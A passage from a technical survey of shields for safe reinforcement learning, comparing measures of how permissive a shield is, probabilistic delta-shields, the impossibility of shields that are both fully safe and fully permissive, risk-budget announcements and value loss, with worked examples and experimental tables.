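Counting plays instead of policies leaves out behaviour in unreachable states. In a task that always ends, one can count the complete plays directly. In the hall with two doors, leaving the right door open scores better by this count, whereas blocking it scored better by penalties.

If a task never ends, there are usually infinitely many plays, so one measures how fast the number of their beginnings grows. Asarin, Cervelle and colleagues (2015), in *Entropy Games and Matrix Multiplication Games*, use the entropy of a set L of infinite plays:

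H(L) = limsup_{n→∞} (1/n) · log₂ |pref_n(L)|

Here pref_n(L) is the set of beginnings of length n. If the entropy is H, the number of beginnings grows by a factor of about 2^H with each step. This factor is the growth rate.

For a memoryless shield, the growth rate is computed from a matrix M with a row and a column for each reachable state. The entry M(s, t) is the number of allowed actions that can lead from s to t. The entries of Mⁿ count the plays with n steps, and the growth rate is the spectral radius of M, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. On the grid, the robot has 2 plays of one step from the start, 6 of two steps, 19 of three and 63 of four. The growth rate is about 3.36, which gives an entropy of 1.75 bits per step. It falls to 3.17 without "south" in the top-middle cell and to 2.73 without "west" at the charger. The growth rate therefore distinguishes the original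 table from the shield without "south", although the average penalty gave both the same score.

Part of this growth comes from the slippery floor. "East" in the top-left cell counts as two continuations because the robot may slide, while "stay" counts as one. If the floor were slippery in more places, the growth rate would rise even though the robot had no more choice.

Growth rates are also a poor measure of liveness. If the controller for the machine that has to settle in production allows at most k returns to testing, the number of plays grows only like a power of n, so the growth rate is 1 whether k is zero or a million. If it allows any finite number of returns, the growth rate is about 1.62. The rate is the same if the controller also lets the machine fail by returning forever, because every finite history can still end in success.

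Asarin and colleagues turn the growth rate into the payoff of a game. Two players, Despot and Tribune, take turns choosing actions, and a third party called People picks the outcome whenever an action has several. Despot tries to minimize the number of plays available to People, and Tribune tries to maximize it. The game can also describe a shield, with Tribune as the designer who chooses a set of safe actions, People as the agent that picks one of them, and Despot as an environment that steers the agent to places where it has little choice. Asarin and colleagues prove that Despot and Tribune both have memoryless optimal strategies, and that comparing the game's value with a given number is in both NP and coNP. *The operator approach to entropy games* (2019) translates these games into stochastic mean-payoff games and derives algorithms that are efficient in practice.

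### Interventions

Unlike these counts, the intervention rate depends on the agent. If π(a | s) is the probability that the agent proposes action a in state s, the rate is

Σ_s d(s) · Σ_{a ∉ θ(s)} π(a | s)

where d(s) is the share of time that the agent spends in s with the shield in place. Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, use an intervention rate of this kind for a simulated vehicle. They monitor it along with the reward and the share of runs that reach the goal, to find out whether a learned controller still works well with its shield after the vehicle has changed.

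The weights d(s) depend on what the shield does after it blocks an action. A robot that always proposes "east" at the start therefore has a far higher intervention rate under a shield that substitutes "stay" than under one that substitutes "north".

For an agent that chooses uniformly at random, the probability of an intervention in state s is 1 − |θ(s)|/|A(s)|. Its intervention rate is therefore one minus the allowed-action ratio weighted by visits:

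Σ_s d(s) · |θ(s)|/|A(s)|

Weighting states by visits solves the problem of unreachable states, but it requires choosing which agent's visits to count. Heck and colleagues measured the share of choices that a classical shield allowed during the first 50 steps. On the larger of their two drone tasks, a cautious agent had more freedom than a random one, which kept 76.2% of its choices. On the smaller task, the cautious agent had less freedom, keeping 55.4% of its choices compared with 72.2% for the random one. So even under a classical shield, a cautious agent does not always have the most freedom.

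The intervention rate also depends on what counts as one choice. In the framework of Heck and colleagues, a choice is a probability distribution over actions. If the shield removes one action from the distribution, it has changed the choice, even if the agent would have drawn a different action. Counting an intervention only when the shield blocks the action the agent draws gives a lower rate.

### When actions cannot be counted

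A steering angle or a motor force can take infinitely many values, so a shield that allows any range of them allows infinitely many actions. The natural replacement for a count is volume. If U is the set of all possible actions and Uˢ(x) is the set that the shield allows in state x, the ratio becomes

vol(Uˢ(x)) / vol(U)

The vehicle in the experiment by Stolz and colleagues chooses a force and a turning rate while it drives among ten round obstacles. A quantity h gives its safety margin for each obstacle, which is the distance to the obstacle minus the braking distance. An action is allowed if

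h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(current state)

for every obstacle, with γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 1, the next margin only has to be zero or more. At γ = 0.1, a margin of ten metres may shrink by at most one metre per step. A smaller γ therefore reduces the allowed volume by excluding fast approaches that would still leave room to brake.

Volume depends on how the designer describes an action. Suppose a vehicle can choose any speed up to 10 metres per second, and the shield allows speeds up to 5, so the ratio is one half. If the designer describes the same actions by their braking distance, which grows with the square of the speed, the ratio is one quarter. Some useful sets have no volume. If a robot's two wheels must turn at exactly the same speed, the allowed pairs of speeds form a line in a square, which has zero area even though the robot can still choose any speed.

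The intervention rate needs no change for continuous actions, but it counts a tiny correction the same as a complete reversal. The shield of Stolz and colleagues and the one in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2025) both replace an unsafe action with the closest safe one, so one could measure the average distance between the proposed and executed actions. This requires a common scale for different kinds of movement. Kim and colleagues' robot turns and then moves, for example, so the designer has to decide how many metres are equivalent to one radian.

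### Counting only good actions

A count of allowed actions may include many that nobody would want to take. *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes* (Milani Fard and Pineau, 2014) avoids this by allowing as many actions as possible while requiring every compliant policy to be nearly optimal. The method is intended for decision support, for example to help doctors, who may reject a system that prescribes a single treatment. If several treatments are almost equally good, the doctor can choose among them based on side effects or cost, which the model leaves out.

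What they call a non-deterministic policy is a multi-strategy Π, and its size is the total number of allowed actions. Its value in a state is the reward that an agent can expect if it always makes the worst allowed choice:

V^Π(s) = min_{a ∈ Π(s)} [ R(s, a) + γ · Σ_t T(s, a, t) · V^Π(t) ]

Here R(s, a) is the average immediate reward, T(s, a, t) is the probability of moving to t, and γ is now the discount factor. One can compute this value by negating all the rewards and solving the resulting ordinary MDP. The multi-strategy is ε-optimal if V^Π(s) ≥ (1 − ε) · V*(s) in every state, where V* is the best possible value.

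*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a shield as any non-deterministic policy. However, a shield usually guarantees safety, while an ε-optimal multi-strategy guarantees reward.

Allowing one action can use up the tolerance needed to allow another. Suppose an agent makes two choices in a row, with no discounting. The best first action gives a reward of 10, and three others give 6 each. The best second action gives 90, and one other gives 86. The best total is 100, so with ε = 0.05 a multi-strategy must guarantee at least 95. One multi-strategy allows all four first actions but only the best second action. Another allows only the best first action but both second actions. Each guarantees 96, and adding any action to either would lower the guarantee to 92. The first allows five actions in total, and the second allows three.

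Milani Fard and Pineau give two methods for finding the largest multi-strategy: a mixed-integer program much like that of Dräger and colleagues, and a search that starts from a "conservative policy" and adds actions while the guarantee holds. The conservative policy allows an action if its immediate reward plus (1 − ε) times the best future reward is at least (1 − ε) times the best total. They state that every ε-optimal multi-strategy that cannot be extended includes this policy, but the example with two choices contradicts this. At the second choice, the action worth 86 passes the test, because 95% of 90 is 85.5. At the first choice, the actions worth 6 fail, because 6 + 85.5 is less than 95. The search therefore starts with three allowed actions, cannot add another, and misses the solution with five, which the mixed-integer program would find.

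In the first application, Milani Fard and Pineau used data from a trial with more than 4,000 depression patients, who had up to four steps of treatment. The model had 19 treatments and described patients by their current step and one of four levels of severity. The reward was 1 for remission. The model had 304 pairs of state and treatment, which was too many for the mixed-integer program, so they used the search. For the second step, an ε of zero gave one treatment for each level of severity. An ε of 1% gave five treatments in total over the four levels, 1.5% gave eight, and 2% gave eleven. The running time rose from 1.4 seconds to almost two minutes.

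They also tested whether such choices help people. Players of an online game moved between Wikipedia pages by clicking on words, and tried to reach as many pages as possible that contained a target word. They had ten attempts. Some players saw highlighted words from a multi-strategy with ε = 0.1, and others had no help. A computer also played by itself with the optimal policy of the model. The table gives the average number of successful pages for the four target words with enough data:

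| Target word | Computer | People without hints | People with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage | 1.88 | 1.94 | 2.63 |
| Military | 4.72 | 4.86 | 5.61 |
| Book | 3.77 | 3.67 | 4.39 |
| Animal | 2.50 | 3.18 | 3.42 |

The difference between people with and without hints was statistically significant for the first three words but not for "animal", where the computer played much worse than people. People with hints did better than people alone or the computer alone. But no group received hints from only the optimal policy, so the experiment does not separate the benefit of having a choice from the benefit of having hints at all.

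### Two shields compared

An agent starts in a state with two actions, L and R, which lead to room L and room R. Room L has ten actions, each of which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Room R has two actions: one gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, and the other causes a crash. The model has 14 state-action pairs in total.

Shield A blocks R at the start and the crash in room R. Shield B blocks five of the actions in room L and also the crash. Both shields are safe, but neither allows all the plays of the other. Only A allows the five actions that B blocks in room L, and only B lets the agent earn 10. The ordering by sets of plays therefore does not rank them. The numerical measures give these results:

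| Measure | Shield A | Shield B | Freer shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed pairs, all states | 12 of 14 | 8 of 14 | A |
| Allowed pairs, reachable states | 11 of 12 | 8 of 14 | A |
| Average share of actions allowed per state | 2/3 | 2/3 | Equal |
| Static penalty, all weights 1 | 2 | 6 | A |
| Dynamic penalty, all weights 1 | 1 | 5 | A |
| Deterministic policies | 10 | 10 | Equal |
| Complete plays | 10 | 6 | A |
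| Interventions per episode, random agent | 0.5 | 0.5 | Equal |
| Interventions per episode, agent heading for the 10 | 1 | 0 | B |
| Best reward | 1 | 10 | B |

A and B both allow 10 policies (1 × 10 × 1 for A and 2 × 5 × 1 for B). A random agent chooses R half of the time, and A then stops it. B never stops it at the start, but stops it half of the time in either room. If an agent seeks the reward of 10, A stops it at the first step and it earns only 1, whereas B never stops it. If an agent instead prefers one of the five actions that B blocks in room L, B stops it once per episode and A never does, but it earns 1 in either case.

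A scores higher than B on most of the counts because they weight every action equally. A blocks only R, while B blocks five of the ten actions in room L, but R is the only way to reach the reward of 10, and the five actions have equally good substitutes. If the designer had modelled the ten actions as one, A would allow three of five pairs and B four. A would also allow only one play, and B would allow that play and one more, so B would be more permissive even by the ordering of plays, although the rewards would be the same. But if each of the ten actions used a different motor and any motor might fail, the spare actions would be useful as backups, and a model that merged them would not show this.

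A designer who already knows what lies behind R can correct the ranking with a weight, as with the right door in the hall. Both penalties favour B if blocking R has a weight above 5 and all other weights stay at 1.

The method of Milani Fard and Pineau uses the rewards to decide which actions to allow. For any ε below 0.9, the largest ε-optimal multi-strategy blocks L at the start and the crash in room R. It allows all ten actions in room L because they are equally good, although no compliant agent ever enters that room. This multi-strategy allows 12 of 14 pairs and ten policies, as many as A. But it allows only one complete play, which earns 10.

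## Can a shield that accepts some risk be both safe and as free as possible?

If a specification allows no risk, the greatest strategy of the safety game makes every policy safe and leaves every safe policy unchanged. Heck and colleagues proved that no shield can do both in general once the specification allows some risk of a crash. The designer must then choose among many safe shields, each as free as it can be without becoming unsafe, or have the agent declare in advance how much risk it will take in each situation that may come next. Declaring the risk keeps every safe policy available but gives the agent more to learn.

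### Comparing each action with the safest one

A zero-risk shield ignores how unlikely an accident is, so it may block almost every action. If every action had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a fatal motor fault, the winning region would be empty and no such shield would exist. The designer could still allow only the safest actions in each state, but this can leave the agent very little choice. Heck and colleagues use this rule as their "classical" shield.

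Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, proposed a looser rule, the δ-shield. Let V_min(s) be the lowest crash probability that any policy can achieve from state s, and let Q_min(s, a) be the lowest it can achieve after action a. In the form that Heck and colleagues analyse, the δ-shield allows a if

δ · Q_min(s, a) ≤ V_min(s)

for a chosen δ between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), an earlier version of the work, gives the two extremes: δ = 1 leaves only the safest actions and δ = 0 blocks nothing. An operator can change δ while the agent is running.

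To compute these probabilities, Jansen and colleagues need a model of everything else that moves, such as the ghosts in Pac-Man or the transporters in a warehouse. They count what these agents do in smaller arenas and turn the counts into probabilities. The resulting MDP leaves out the rewards, so it doesn't have to record which coins Pac-Man has already eaten. In their experiments, this made it at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the full model. A model checker, a program that computes such probabilities exactly, then finds the risk of every action.

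A three-step example from Heck and colleagues shows that checking each action separately does not limit the total risk. At each of the first two steps, a robot chooses between a careful action, which is harmless, and a risky one, which causes a crash with probability 0.1. At the third step, it crashes with probability 0.1 whatever it does. The specification allows a total crash probability of up to 0.2.

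| Risky actions taken | Total crash probability | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | Yes |
| One | 0.19 | Yes |
| Two | 0.271 | No |

No value of δ makes the δ-shield allow the risky action exactly once, because the shield compares the same numbers at both steps, 0.1 for the careful action and 0.19 for the risky one. If δ is at most about 0.53, the shield allows the risky action both times, and the robot can exceed the limit. If δ is larger, the shield blocks it both times, although the robot could safely have taken it once.

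The rule also becomes very strict in states where the agent can avoid all risk. V_min(s) is zero there, so every positive δ blocks every action that carries any risk. An additive version avoids this problem by limiting the difference between the two probabilities instead of their ratio. However, the additive version still treats both steps of the example alike, since the difference is 0.09 each time.

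Heck and colleagues prove that for every δ strictly between 0 and 1, the shield can allow too much risk in some cases and block actions unnecessarily in others. Suppose the limit is 0.2, δ is 0.5, and the safest action carries a risk of 0.2. The shield also allows an action with a risk of 0.28, which exceeds the limit on its own. If instead one action is harmless and the other carries a risk of 0.2, the shield blocks the second action even though every policy meets the limit.

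Local thresholds remain in use because they are easy to compute. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* allows an action if the agent can then stay safe for a fixed number of steps with probability at least 1 − θ. If no action qualifies, it allows those that are close to the safest. It keeps no record of the risks the agent has already taken, and the paper acknowledges that the guarantee can therefore fail. Suppose a robot can repeatedly take a 5% risk of crashing and then return to a safe place. With θ = 0.05, the shield allows this every time, and the probability of a crash within 20 rounds is 64%.

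### What the shield cannot see

A shield with memory could solve the three-step problem by allowing the risky action once and then blocking it. To find out what memory can achieve in general, Heck and colleagues define a shield as a function of the history so far, including the agent's earlier choices, and the choice the agent now proposes, which is a probability distribution over actions. The shield returns the same distribution or a different one.

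Applying the shield after every possible history turns a policy π into a shielded policy T(π). The shield allows π if T(π) = π. A policy is safe if its crash probability is within the limit. The two demands on the shield are then:

- **Strong safety:** T(π) is safe for every policy π.
- **Strong permissiveness:** T(π) = π for every safe policy π.

Alshiekh and colleagues called these requirements correctness and minimum interference, and the classical shield meets both when no risk is allowed. A shield that could inspect the agent's whole policy could meet both for any risk limit that some policy can meet. It would compute the policy's crash probability and replace the policy only if that probability exceeded the limit. But an actual shield observes only what the agent does in the current run.

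The counterexample has five states: a start, a left room, a right room, a crash and a safe exit. Chance sends the robot to one of the two rooms with equal probability. In each room the robot can leave safely or take an action that certainly causes a crash. The limit is 0.5, so the robot may take the fatal action in one room but not in both. (Think of it as a stand-in for any risk that is affordable on one branch only.)

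Suppose a shield meets both demands. A policy that takes the fatal action in whichever room it enters crashes with probability 1, so the shield has to change the policy's choice in at least one room.

1. If the shield changes the choice in the left room, take a second policy that is fatal on the left and safe on the right. Its crash probability is 0.5, so it is safe. In the left room, the shield sees the same history and the same proposal as before, so it changes this policy too. That violates strong permissiveness.
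2. If the shield leaves the choice in the left room unchanged, it has to change the one in the right room. It then also changes a policy that is safe on the left and fatal on the right, which again violates strong permissiveness.

Memory cannot help because the robot visits only one room in each run, and the record of that run does not show what the robot would have done in the other room.

The same argument works for every limit strictly between 0 and 1 if some runs end at random before the robot reaches a room. For a limit of 0.1, the robot could crash at once with probability 0.05, reach the exit with probability 0.85, and enter each of the two rooms with probability 0.05. The total probability of crashing is then exactly 0.1 if one room is fatal and 0.15 if both are.

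Heck and colleagues also give the general reason, which is that a shield checks each history separately. If it allows two policies, it must also allow any policy that behaves like the first after some histories and like the second after others. Such a mixture of safe policies is always safe when no risk is accepted, but it may be unsafe under a positive risk limit, as the example of the two rooms shows. Liveness objectives had a similar problem, because a strategy that allowed every finite beginning of a losing play also had to allow the play itself.

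Jansen and colleagues had already noted in 2020 that there was no notion of a maximally permissive policy for probabilistic guarantees. The theorem explains why no single best policy can exist, but it does not rule out weaker guarantees.

### Assuming the best or the worst about other branches

Since the shield has no information about what the agent would have done on other branches, it can rely on an assumption. The optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have taken the safest actions there, and the pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous ones.

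The optimistic shield keeps a running total called the incurred risk. Let h_k be the history up to step k, s_k the state at that step and d_k the distribution over actions that the agent chose there. Then

irisk = Σ_k Pr(h_k) · (Q_min(s_k, d_k) − V_min(s_k))

The bracket is the amount by which the choice raises the lowest achievable crash probability. Pr(h_k) is the probability of reaching that point, given the agent's choices. The sum includes the choice the agent is now proposing. If the limit is ν and the start is s₀, the shield allows that choice as long as the sum is at most ν − V_min(s₀).

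In the three-step example, this allowance is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. If the robot tosses a coin at the first step to choose between the careful and the risky action, the incurred risk is 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.045. This is below the allowance, so the optimistic shield allows the coin toss.

Now suppose the robot always takes the risky action at the second step. If the coin chose the careful action first, the total rises to 0.09. If it chose the risky one and the robot survived, the total rises to about 0.086. Neither total exceeds 0.1, so the shield never intervenes, but the policy's overall crash probability is 0.23, above the limit. On each branch, the shield counted only the risk taken on that branch.

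The pessimistic shield instead uses the highest possible crash probability, which is 0.271 at the start of the example. It adds up how far the agent's choices have reduced this worst case, a total called the incurred safety. This total must reach at least 0.271 − 0.2 = 0.071 before the agent may take any actions other than the safest ones. The coin toss would reduce the worst case by only 0.0405, so the shield replaces it with the careful action, which reduces the worst case by 0.081. The robot can then take the risky action at the second step.

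This intervention is sometimes unnecessary. A robot that tossed the coin first and was careful afterwards would crash with a probability of only 0.145. The shield blocks the coin toss anyway because the robot might be reckless later.

Each shield fully meets one of the two demands and partly meets the other:

| Shield | Safety | Permissiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Weak: after any history, some safe policy would have made the same choices so far | Strong: it never changes a safe policy |
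| Pessimistic | Strong: every shielded policy is safe | Weak: it changes a choice only if some unsafe policy would have made the same choices so far |

The optimistic shield never changes a safe policy because the risk incurred along one history is only part of the policy's total extra risk. If the total is within the allowance, so is each part. However, this shield guarantees very little safety in the two-room example, where it allows the fatal action in both rooms, so a crash can be certain. The pessimistic shield allows that action in neither room, so it guarantees very little freedom.

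(*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding* uses the word "optimistic" for a different kind of doubt, about the transition probabilities. If the data put the risk of an action between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, an optimistic shield in that sense allows the action and a robust one blocks it.)

### Safe shields with nothing left to add

A designer who needs strong safety can do better than the pessimistic shield. Heck and colleagues call a safe shield saturated if no safe shield allows the same policies and at least one more. They prove that a saturated shield exists for every MDP and every limit that some policy can meet.

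The two-room example has infinitely many safe shields that are as free as possible. For any p between 0 and 1, a shield can let the robot choose the fatal action with probability up to p on the left and up to 1 − p on the right, which keeps the crash probability to at most p/2 + (1 − p)/2 = 0.5. At p = 1 the robot has complete freedom on the left and none on the right, and at p = 0.5 it has some freedom in both rooms. In the terms used for games, each of these shields is maximal, but none is greatest because none is more permissive than another.

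Shields ordered by the sets of policies they allow form a lattice, which means that any two shields have a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. The upper bound allows a choice if at least one of the two shields allows it, and the lower bound allows a choice only if both do. The classical shield is at the bottom of the lattice, and the shield that never intervenes is at the top.

Lower bounds of safe shields are always safe, but upper bounds may not be. For example, the upper bound of the shields for p = 1 and p = 0 allows the fatal action in both rooms. The upper bound of all saturated shields is the optimistic shield. The pessimistic shield lies below all saturated shields, and Heck and colleagues conjecture that it is their greatest lower bound.

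A designer therefore has to decide which risks to allow. Dräger and colleagues used penalties, which led to an NP-hard optimisation problem. Heck and colleagues use a log of what an agent has tried to do. Their offline construction starts with the classical shield and adds the logged choices one at a time, each with the earlier choices that led to it. After each addition, it computes the crash probability of the most dangerous policy that the enlarged shield allows. If that probability exceeds the limit, it discards the addition.

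For every choice in the log, the finished shield makes the same decision as some saturated shield. But the result depends on the order of the log. If the first entry is the fatal action on the left, the algorithm accepts it and then has to reject the fatal action on the right. A pointless risk near the start of the log can also use up the allowance that a useful one needs. Heck and colleagues suggest filtering the early entries to reduce this problem.

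The online construction needs no log. It uses the classical shield for the first episode. It then adds the agent's choices from that episode to the shield where this is safe, and uses the enlarged shield for the next episode. The shield therefore blocks a risky choice the first time the agent tries it but may allow it the next time.

Updating the shield during the episode, so that the agent doesn't have to wait, would be unsafe. If a robot entered the left room and proposed the fatal action, the shield would approve it because no other risk is on record. If chance had sent the robot to the right room instead, the shield would have approved the fatal action there. The robot would crash in every case, although each version of the shield was safe by itself.

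### How much freedom the new shields add

Heck and colleagues compared the shields on four models: a slippery corridor with a pit (15 states), a power management task in which a device must serve requests before its battery runs out (797 states), and two drone delivery tasks (1,859 and about 87,000 states). On each model, they used three agents (a greedy one trained only for reward, a cautious one and a random one) and three limits.

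For each combination, they report the crash probability of the shielded agent and the expected share of its choices that the shield allowed in the first 50 steps. They computed both numbers exactly for most shields, but for the optimistic and online shields they ran three simulations of a million steps each. They built each offline shield from a million steps of the same agent's behaviour.

The table gives selected results. Each entry lists the crash probability, then the share of allowed choices. The memoryless shield is a version of the offline shield that decides from the current state alone.

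| Model, agent and limit | Crash probability without shield | Classical | Additive δ-shield | Offline | Memoryless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, greedy, 0.1 | 0.125 | 0; 2.0% | 0; 2.0% | 0.100; 20.2% | 0; 2.0% |
| Corridor, greedy, 0.2 | 0.125 | 0; 2.0% | 0.125; 73.5% | 0.125; 96.8% | 0.125; 73.5% |
| Power, greedy, 0.05 | 0.479 | 0; 77.1% | 0.479; 100% | 0.050; 84.8% | 0.044; 84.4% |
| Small drone task, greedy, 0.2 | 0.240 | 0; 20.7% | 0.240; 100% | 0.200; 65.6% | 0.054; 23.9% |
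| Small drone task, cautious, 0.2 | 0.014 | 0; 55.4% | 0.014; 100% | 0.011; 85.5% | 0.001; 64.0% |
| Small drone task, random, 0.2 | 0.962 | 0; 72.2% | 0.052; 83.9% | 0; 72.2% | 0.027; 81.2% |
| Large drone task, greedy, 0.2 | 0.912 | 0; 16.0% | 0.139; 91.5% | 0.200; 74.3% | 0; 16.0% |

The additive δ-shield often behaved either like the classical shield or as if there were no shield. For the greedy agent in the power management task, it left the crash probability at 0.479 whether the limit was 0.05 or 0.01. In a few cases it happened to stay within the limit while allowing more than any of the shields with a guarantee, as the last two rows show. The multiplicative δ-shield never allowed risk in these tests, because zero risk was achievable in all four models.

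The offline shield allowed more than the classical one in most cases, and with the greedy agents it often used the whole permitted risk. The online shield came close to it. In the corridor with a limit of 0.1, for example, it allowed 20.4% of the greedy agent's choices.

The offline shield gains more when the agent repeats itself. With the random agent on the small drone task it gained nothing, while the memoryless version gained nine percentage points. A random agent seldom goes through the same long history twice, so a shield that stores decisions by history can rarely reuse them. This would also explain why the offline shield blocked some choices of the cautious drone agent. That agent met the limit of 0.2 without any shield, so a strongly permissive shield would have allowed all its choices.

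The extra computation was modest. On the small drone task, the classical shield could process about 2,700 choices a second, the offline shield 1,600 and the online shield 700. The constructed shields needed up to about 430 megabytes of extra memory, while the simpler ones needed at most 14.

### The same shield with three different scores

The classical shield's three scores on the small drone task show again that the share of allowed choices depends on the agent as well as the shield. Comparing scores across agents can therefore put shields in the wrong order. The offline shield built for the greedy drone agent scores 65.6% with that agent, less than the classical shield scores with the random agent, even though the offline shield allows every policy that the classical shield allows, and more.

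Very low scores may also come from the shield blocking the same proposal repeatedly, as with the robot that keeps proposing "east" at the start of the grid. In the corridor, 2.0% of 50 steps is one allowed choice, so the shield may have blocked the same proposal 49 times. At a limit of 0.1, the score rises to 20.2%, or about nine more allowed choices per episode, but this increase does not measure how many more policies the shield allows or how much more reward they earn.

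### Letting the agent announce its risks

The impossibility theorem concerns shields that do not know what the agent would do on other branches. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) make the agent supply this information. They add to every state a risk budget q, the highest crash probability the agent may still have from there on. At the start, q equals the limit.

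At each step the agent chooses a distribution over actions and also announces a budget for every state that might come next. If x_a is the probability of action a, and α(t) is the budget announced for state t, the shield requires that

Σ_a x_a · Σ_t P(s, a, t) · α(t) ≤ q and α(t) ≥ β(t) for every t

Here P(s, a, t) is the probability that action a leads from s to t, and β(t) is the lowest achievable crash probability from t, or a slight overestimate of it. In a crash state, β is 1. The first condition prevents the agent from planning to use more risk on average than its budget allows. The second prevents it from announcing a budget that no policy could meet.

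In the three-step example, the robot starts with a budget of 0.2. If it takes the risky action first, the first condition becomes 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × α ≤ 0.2, so it can carry at most 0.111 into the second step. At that step, the careful action requires a budget of 0.1 and the risky one requires 0.19, so the robot can choose the risky one only about 12% of the time. If it takes the careful action first, it keeps its budget of 0.2 and can take the risky action freely at the second step.

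With the two rooms, the announced budgets must average at most 0.5. The robot can announce 1 for the left room and 0 for the right, or the reverse, or 0.5 for each. Every way of using the full budget corresponds to one of the saturated shields with parameter p. The designer no longer has to choose among these shields, because the robot chooses one before it knows which room it will enter.

Any policy that obeys the two conditions is safe. The budget never rises on average, and it is 1 after a crash, so the crash probability cannot exceed the budget at the start. If β is exact, the agent can also reproduce any safe policy by announcing that policy's true crash probability for each next state. This satisfies both conditions and leaves the reward unchanged, so the best policy the shield allows is the best safe policy overall. In practice, an algorithm computes a close upper estimate of β. Hamel-De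 le Court and colleagues prove that the loss of reward from using this estimate shrinks to zero as the estimate improves, as long as some policy has a crash probability strictly below the limit.

These results do not contradict the impossibility theorem, because the shield receives an input that an ordinary policy does not provide. To use the shield with an existing controller that makes no announcements, someone would have to add them, which again means deciding where the controller may take risks. The method is therefore better suited to agents that learn behind the shield from the start.

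The learning problem becomes larger because budgets are real numbers and the agent has to choose one for every possible next state. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks with limits between 0.001 and 0.05. The shielded learner stayed within the limit throughout training and reached nearly the highest possible reward in the four grid worlds. It learned slightly more slowly than the same algorithm without a shield on most tasks, and much more slowly on two where the robot has to cross a field of lava. In those two tasks, the unshielded learner could head straight for the goal, while the shielded one had to find a bridge or a way round. Two common methods that build the limit into the learning algorithm earned less reward on every task.

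The method also requires knowing the exact probabilities that matter for safety. *ProSh* (2025) instead learns an estimate of the risk, so its guarantee depends on how accurate that estimate is. Its theory focuses on deterministic environments, where each action has only one possible result and the agent doesn't have to divide its budget among several. For random outcomes, the paper suggests learning a separate function to guide this division.

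Some specifications need more than one risk budget. In *SC2*, Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli allow one probability requirement to contain another. In their experiments, a state is acceptable if the agent, starting there, will avoid all unsafe states with a probability of at least 0.6. The agent must remain in acceptable states forever with a probability of at least 0.5, or 0.9 in a stricter version. An engineer might use a rule like this if a human has to take over whenever the probability of staying safe falls too low.

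The agent announces a separate value for each of the two requirements. If a neural network outputs a combination of action probabilities and announcements that breaks the rules, the program blends it with a permitted combination until the result is acceptable. The method still guarantees that the agent is safe during training and that the best policy it can learn is the best of all safe policies.

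Shields of this kind limit how often the agent may take an action, and the limit changes with the budget, so a count of allowed actions describes them poorly. In the three-step example, the robot can still take either action after one risky action, so the count is two out of two, even though it can choose one of them only 12% of the time.

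## Does a freer shield allow a better final policy?

Value loss measures how much a shield lowers the best reward that an agent can earn safely. Let V(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π from the starting state. Let Π_safe be the set of policies that meet the specification, and Π(θ) the set that a shield θ allows. The value loss of the shield is

loss(θ) = max_{π ∈ Π_safe} V(π) − max_{π ∈ Π_safe ∩ Π(θ)} V(π)

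The loss is never negative. Both terms cover only safe policies, so the reward earned by any unsafe policies the shield allows does not reduce the loss. If the task has costs instead of rewards, the loss is the lowest cost of any safe policy the shield allows minus the lowest cost of any safe policy.

### When one shield contains another

If a safe shield θ allows every policy that another safe shield θ′ allows, the best reward achievable under θ is at least as high as under θ′, since having more policies to choose from cannot lower the maximum reward. It may not be any higher, because the best policy under θ may already be allowed by θ′.

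A shield that is freer by count or penalty may not allow a better final policy. In the example with rooms L and R, shield A allowed 12 of 14 state-action pairs and had a loss of 9, while shield B allowed 8 and had no loss. This can happen with any two safe memoryless shields if neither contains the other. Suppose an agent behind θ′ can reach state s and take action a there, but an agent behind θ cannot. If that action earns the only reward in the task, an agent behind θ earns nothing, however many other actions θ allows. So θ is at least as good as θ′ for every possible reward only if it allows everything an agent can actually do behind θ′. A designer who doesn't know the rewards can therefore rely on checking whether one shield's allowed set contains the other's, but not on comparing the sizes of those sets.

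### A perfect filter loses nothing

If the specification allows no risk, the greatest strategy of the safety game allows every safe policy. The two maxima in the definition are then equal, so the value loss is zero whatever the rewards are.

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, extend this to continuous states and to agents that don't know about the shield. They use the control engineers' term "safety filter" for what is in effect a post-shield. Let Ω* be the winning region, the states from which an agent can stay safe forever. A perfect filter φ passes on every safe action unchanged and replaces every other action with a safe one. The theorem assumes that such a filter exists, that every training run starts in Ω*, that the rewards are bounded, and that neither the environment nor the filter changes over time. It has three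 parts:

- The agent never leaves Ω* during training, whatever it proposes.
- A learning algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges with the filter in place, as long as its usual conditions, such as sufficient exploration, still hold.
- If the learned policy is within ε of the best possible reward in the filtered environment, then the same policy run through the same filter is within ε of the best safe policy.

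The proof of the last part compares two equations. In the filtered environment, the best value of a state satisfies

V(s) = max_a [ r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ · E V(s′) ]

where γ is the discount factor and s′ is the state that follows φ(s, a). As a runs through all actions, φ(s, a) runs through exactly the safe ones. The maximum is therefore the same as if the agent could choose only among safe actions, and with discounting the equation has only one solution. The rule for replacing unsafe actions has no effect on this solution. On the grid with the pit, a robot can earn the same best reward whether the filter turns "east" into "stay" or into "north", because it can learn to propose the right move itself.

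Oh and colleagues summarise the result as showing that a "sufficiently permissive" filter does not reduce final performance. In the theorem, this means a perfect filter, one that intervenes only when an action could take the agent out of Ω*. For a single known task, the filter only has to allow the actions of one best safe policy in the states that policy visits. But a filter that has to work for every task cannot block any safe action in a state the agent could reach, since that action might earn the reward.

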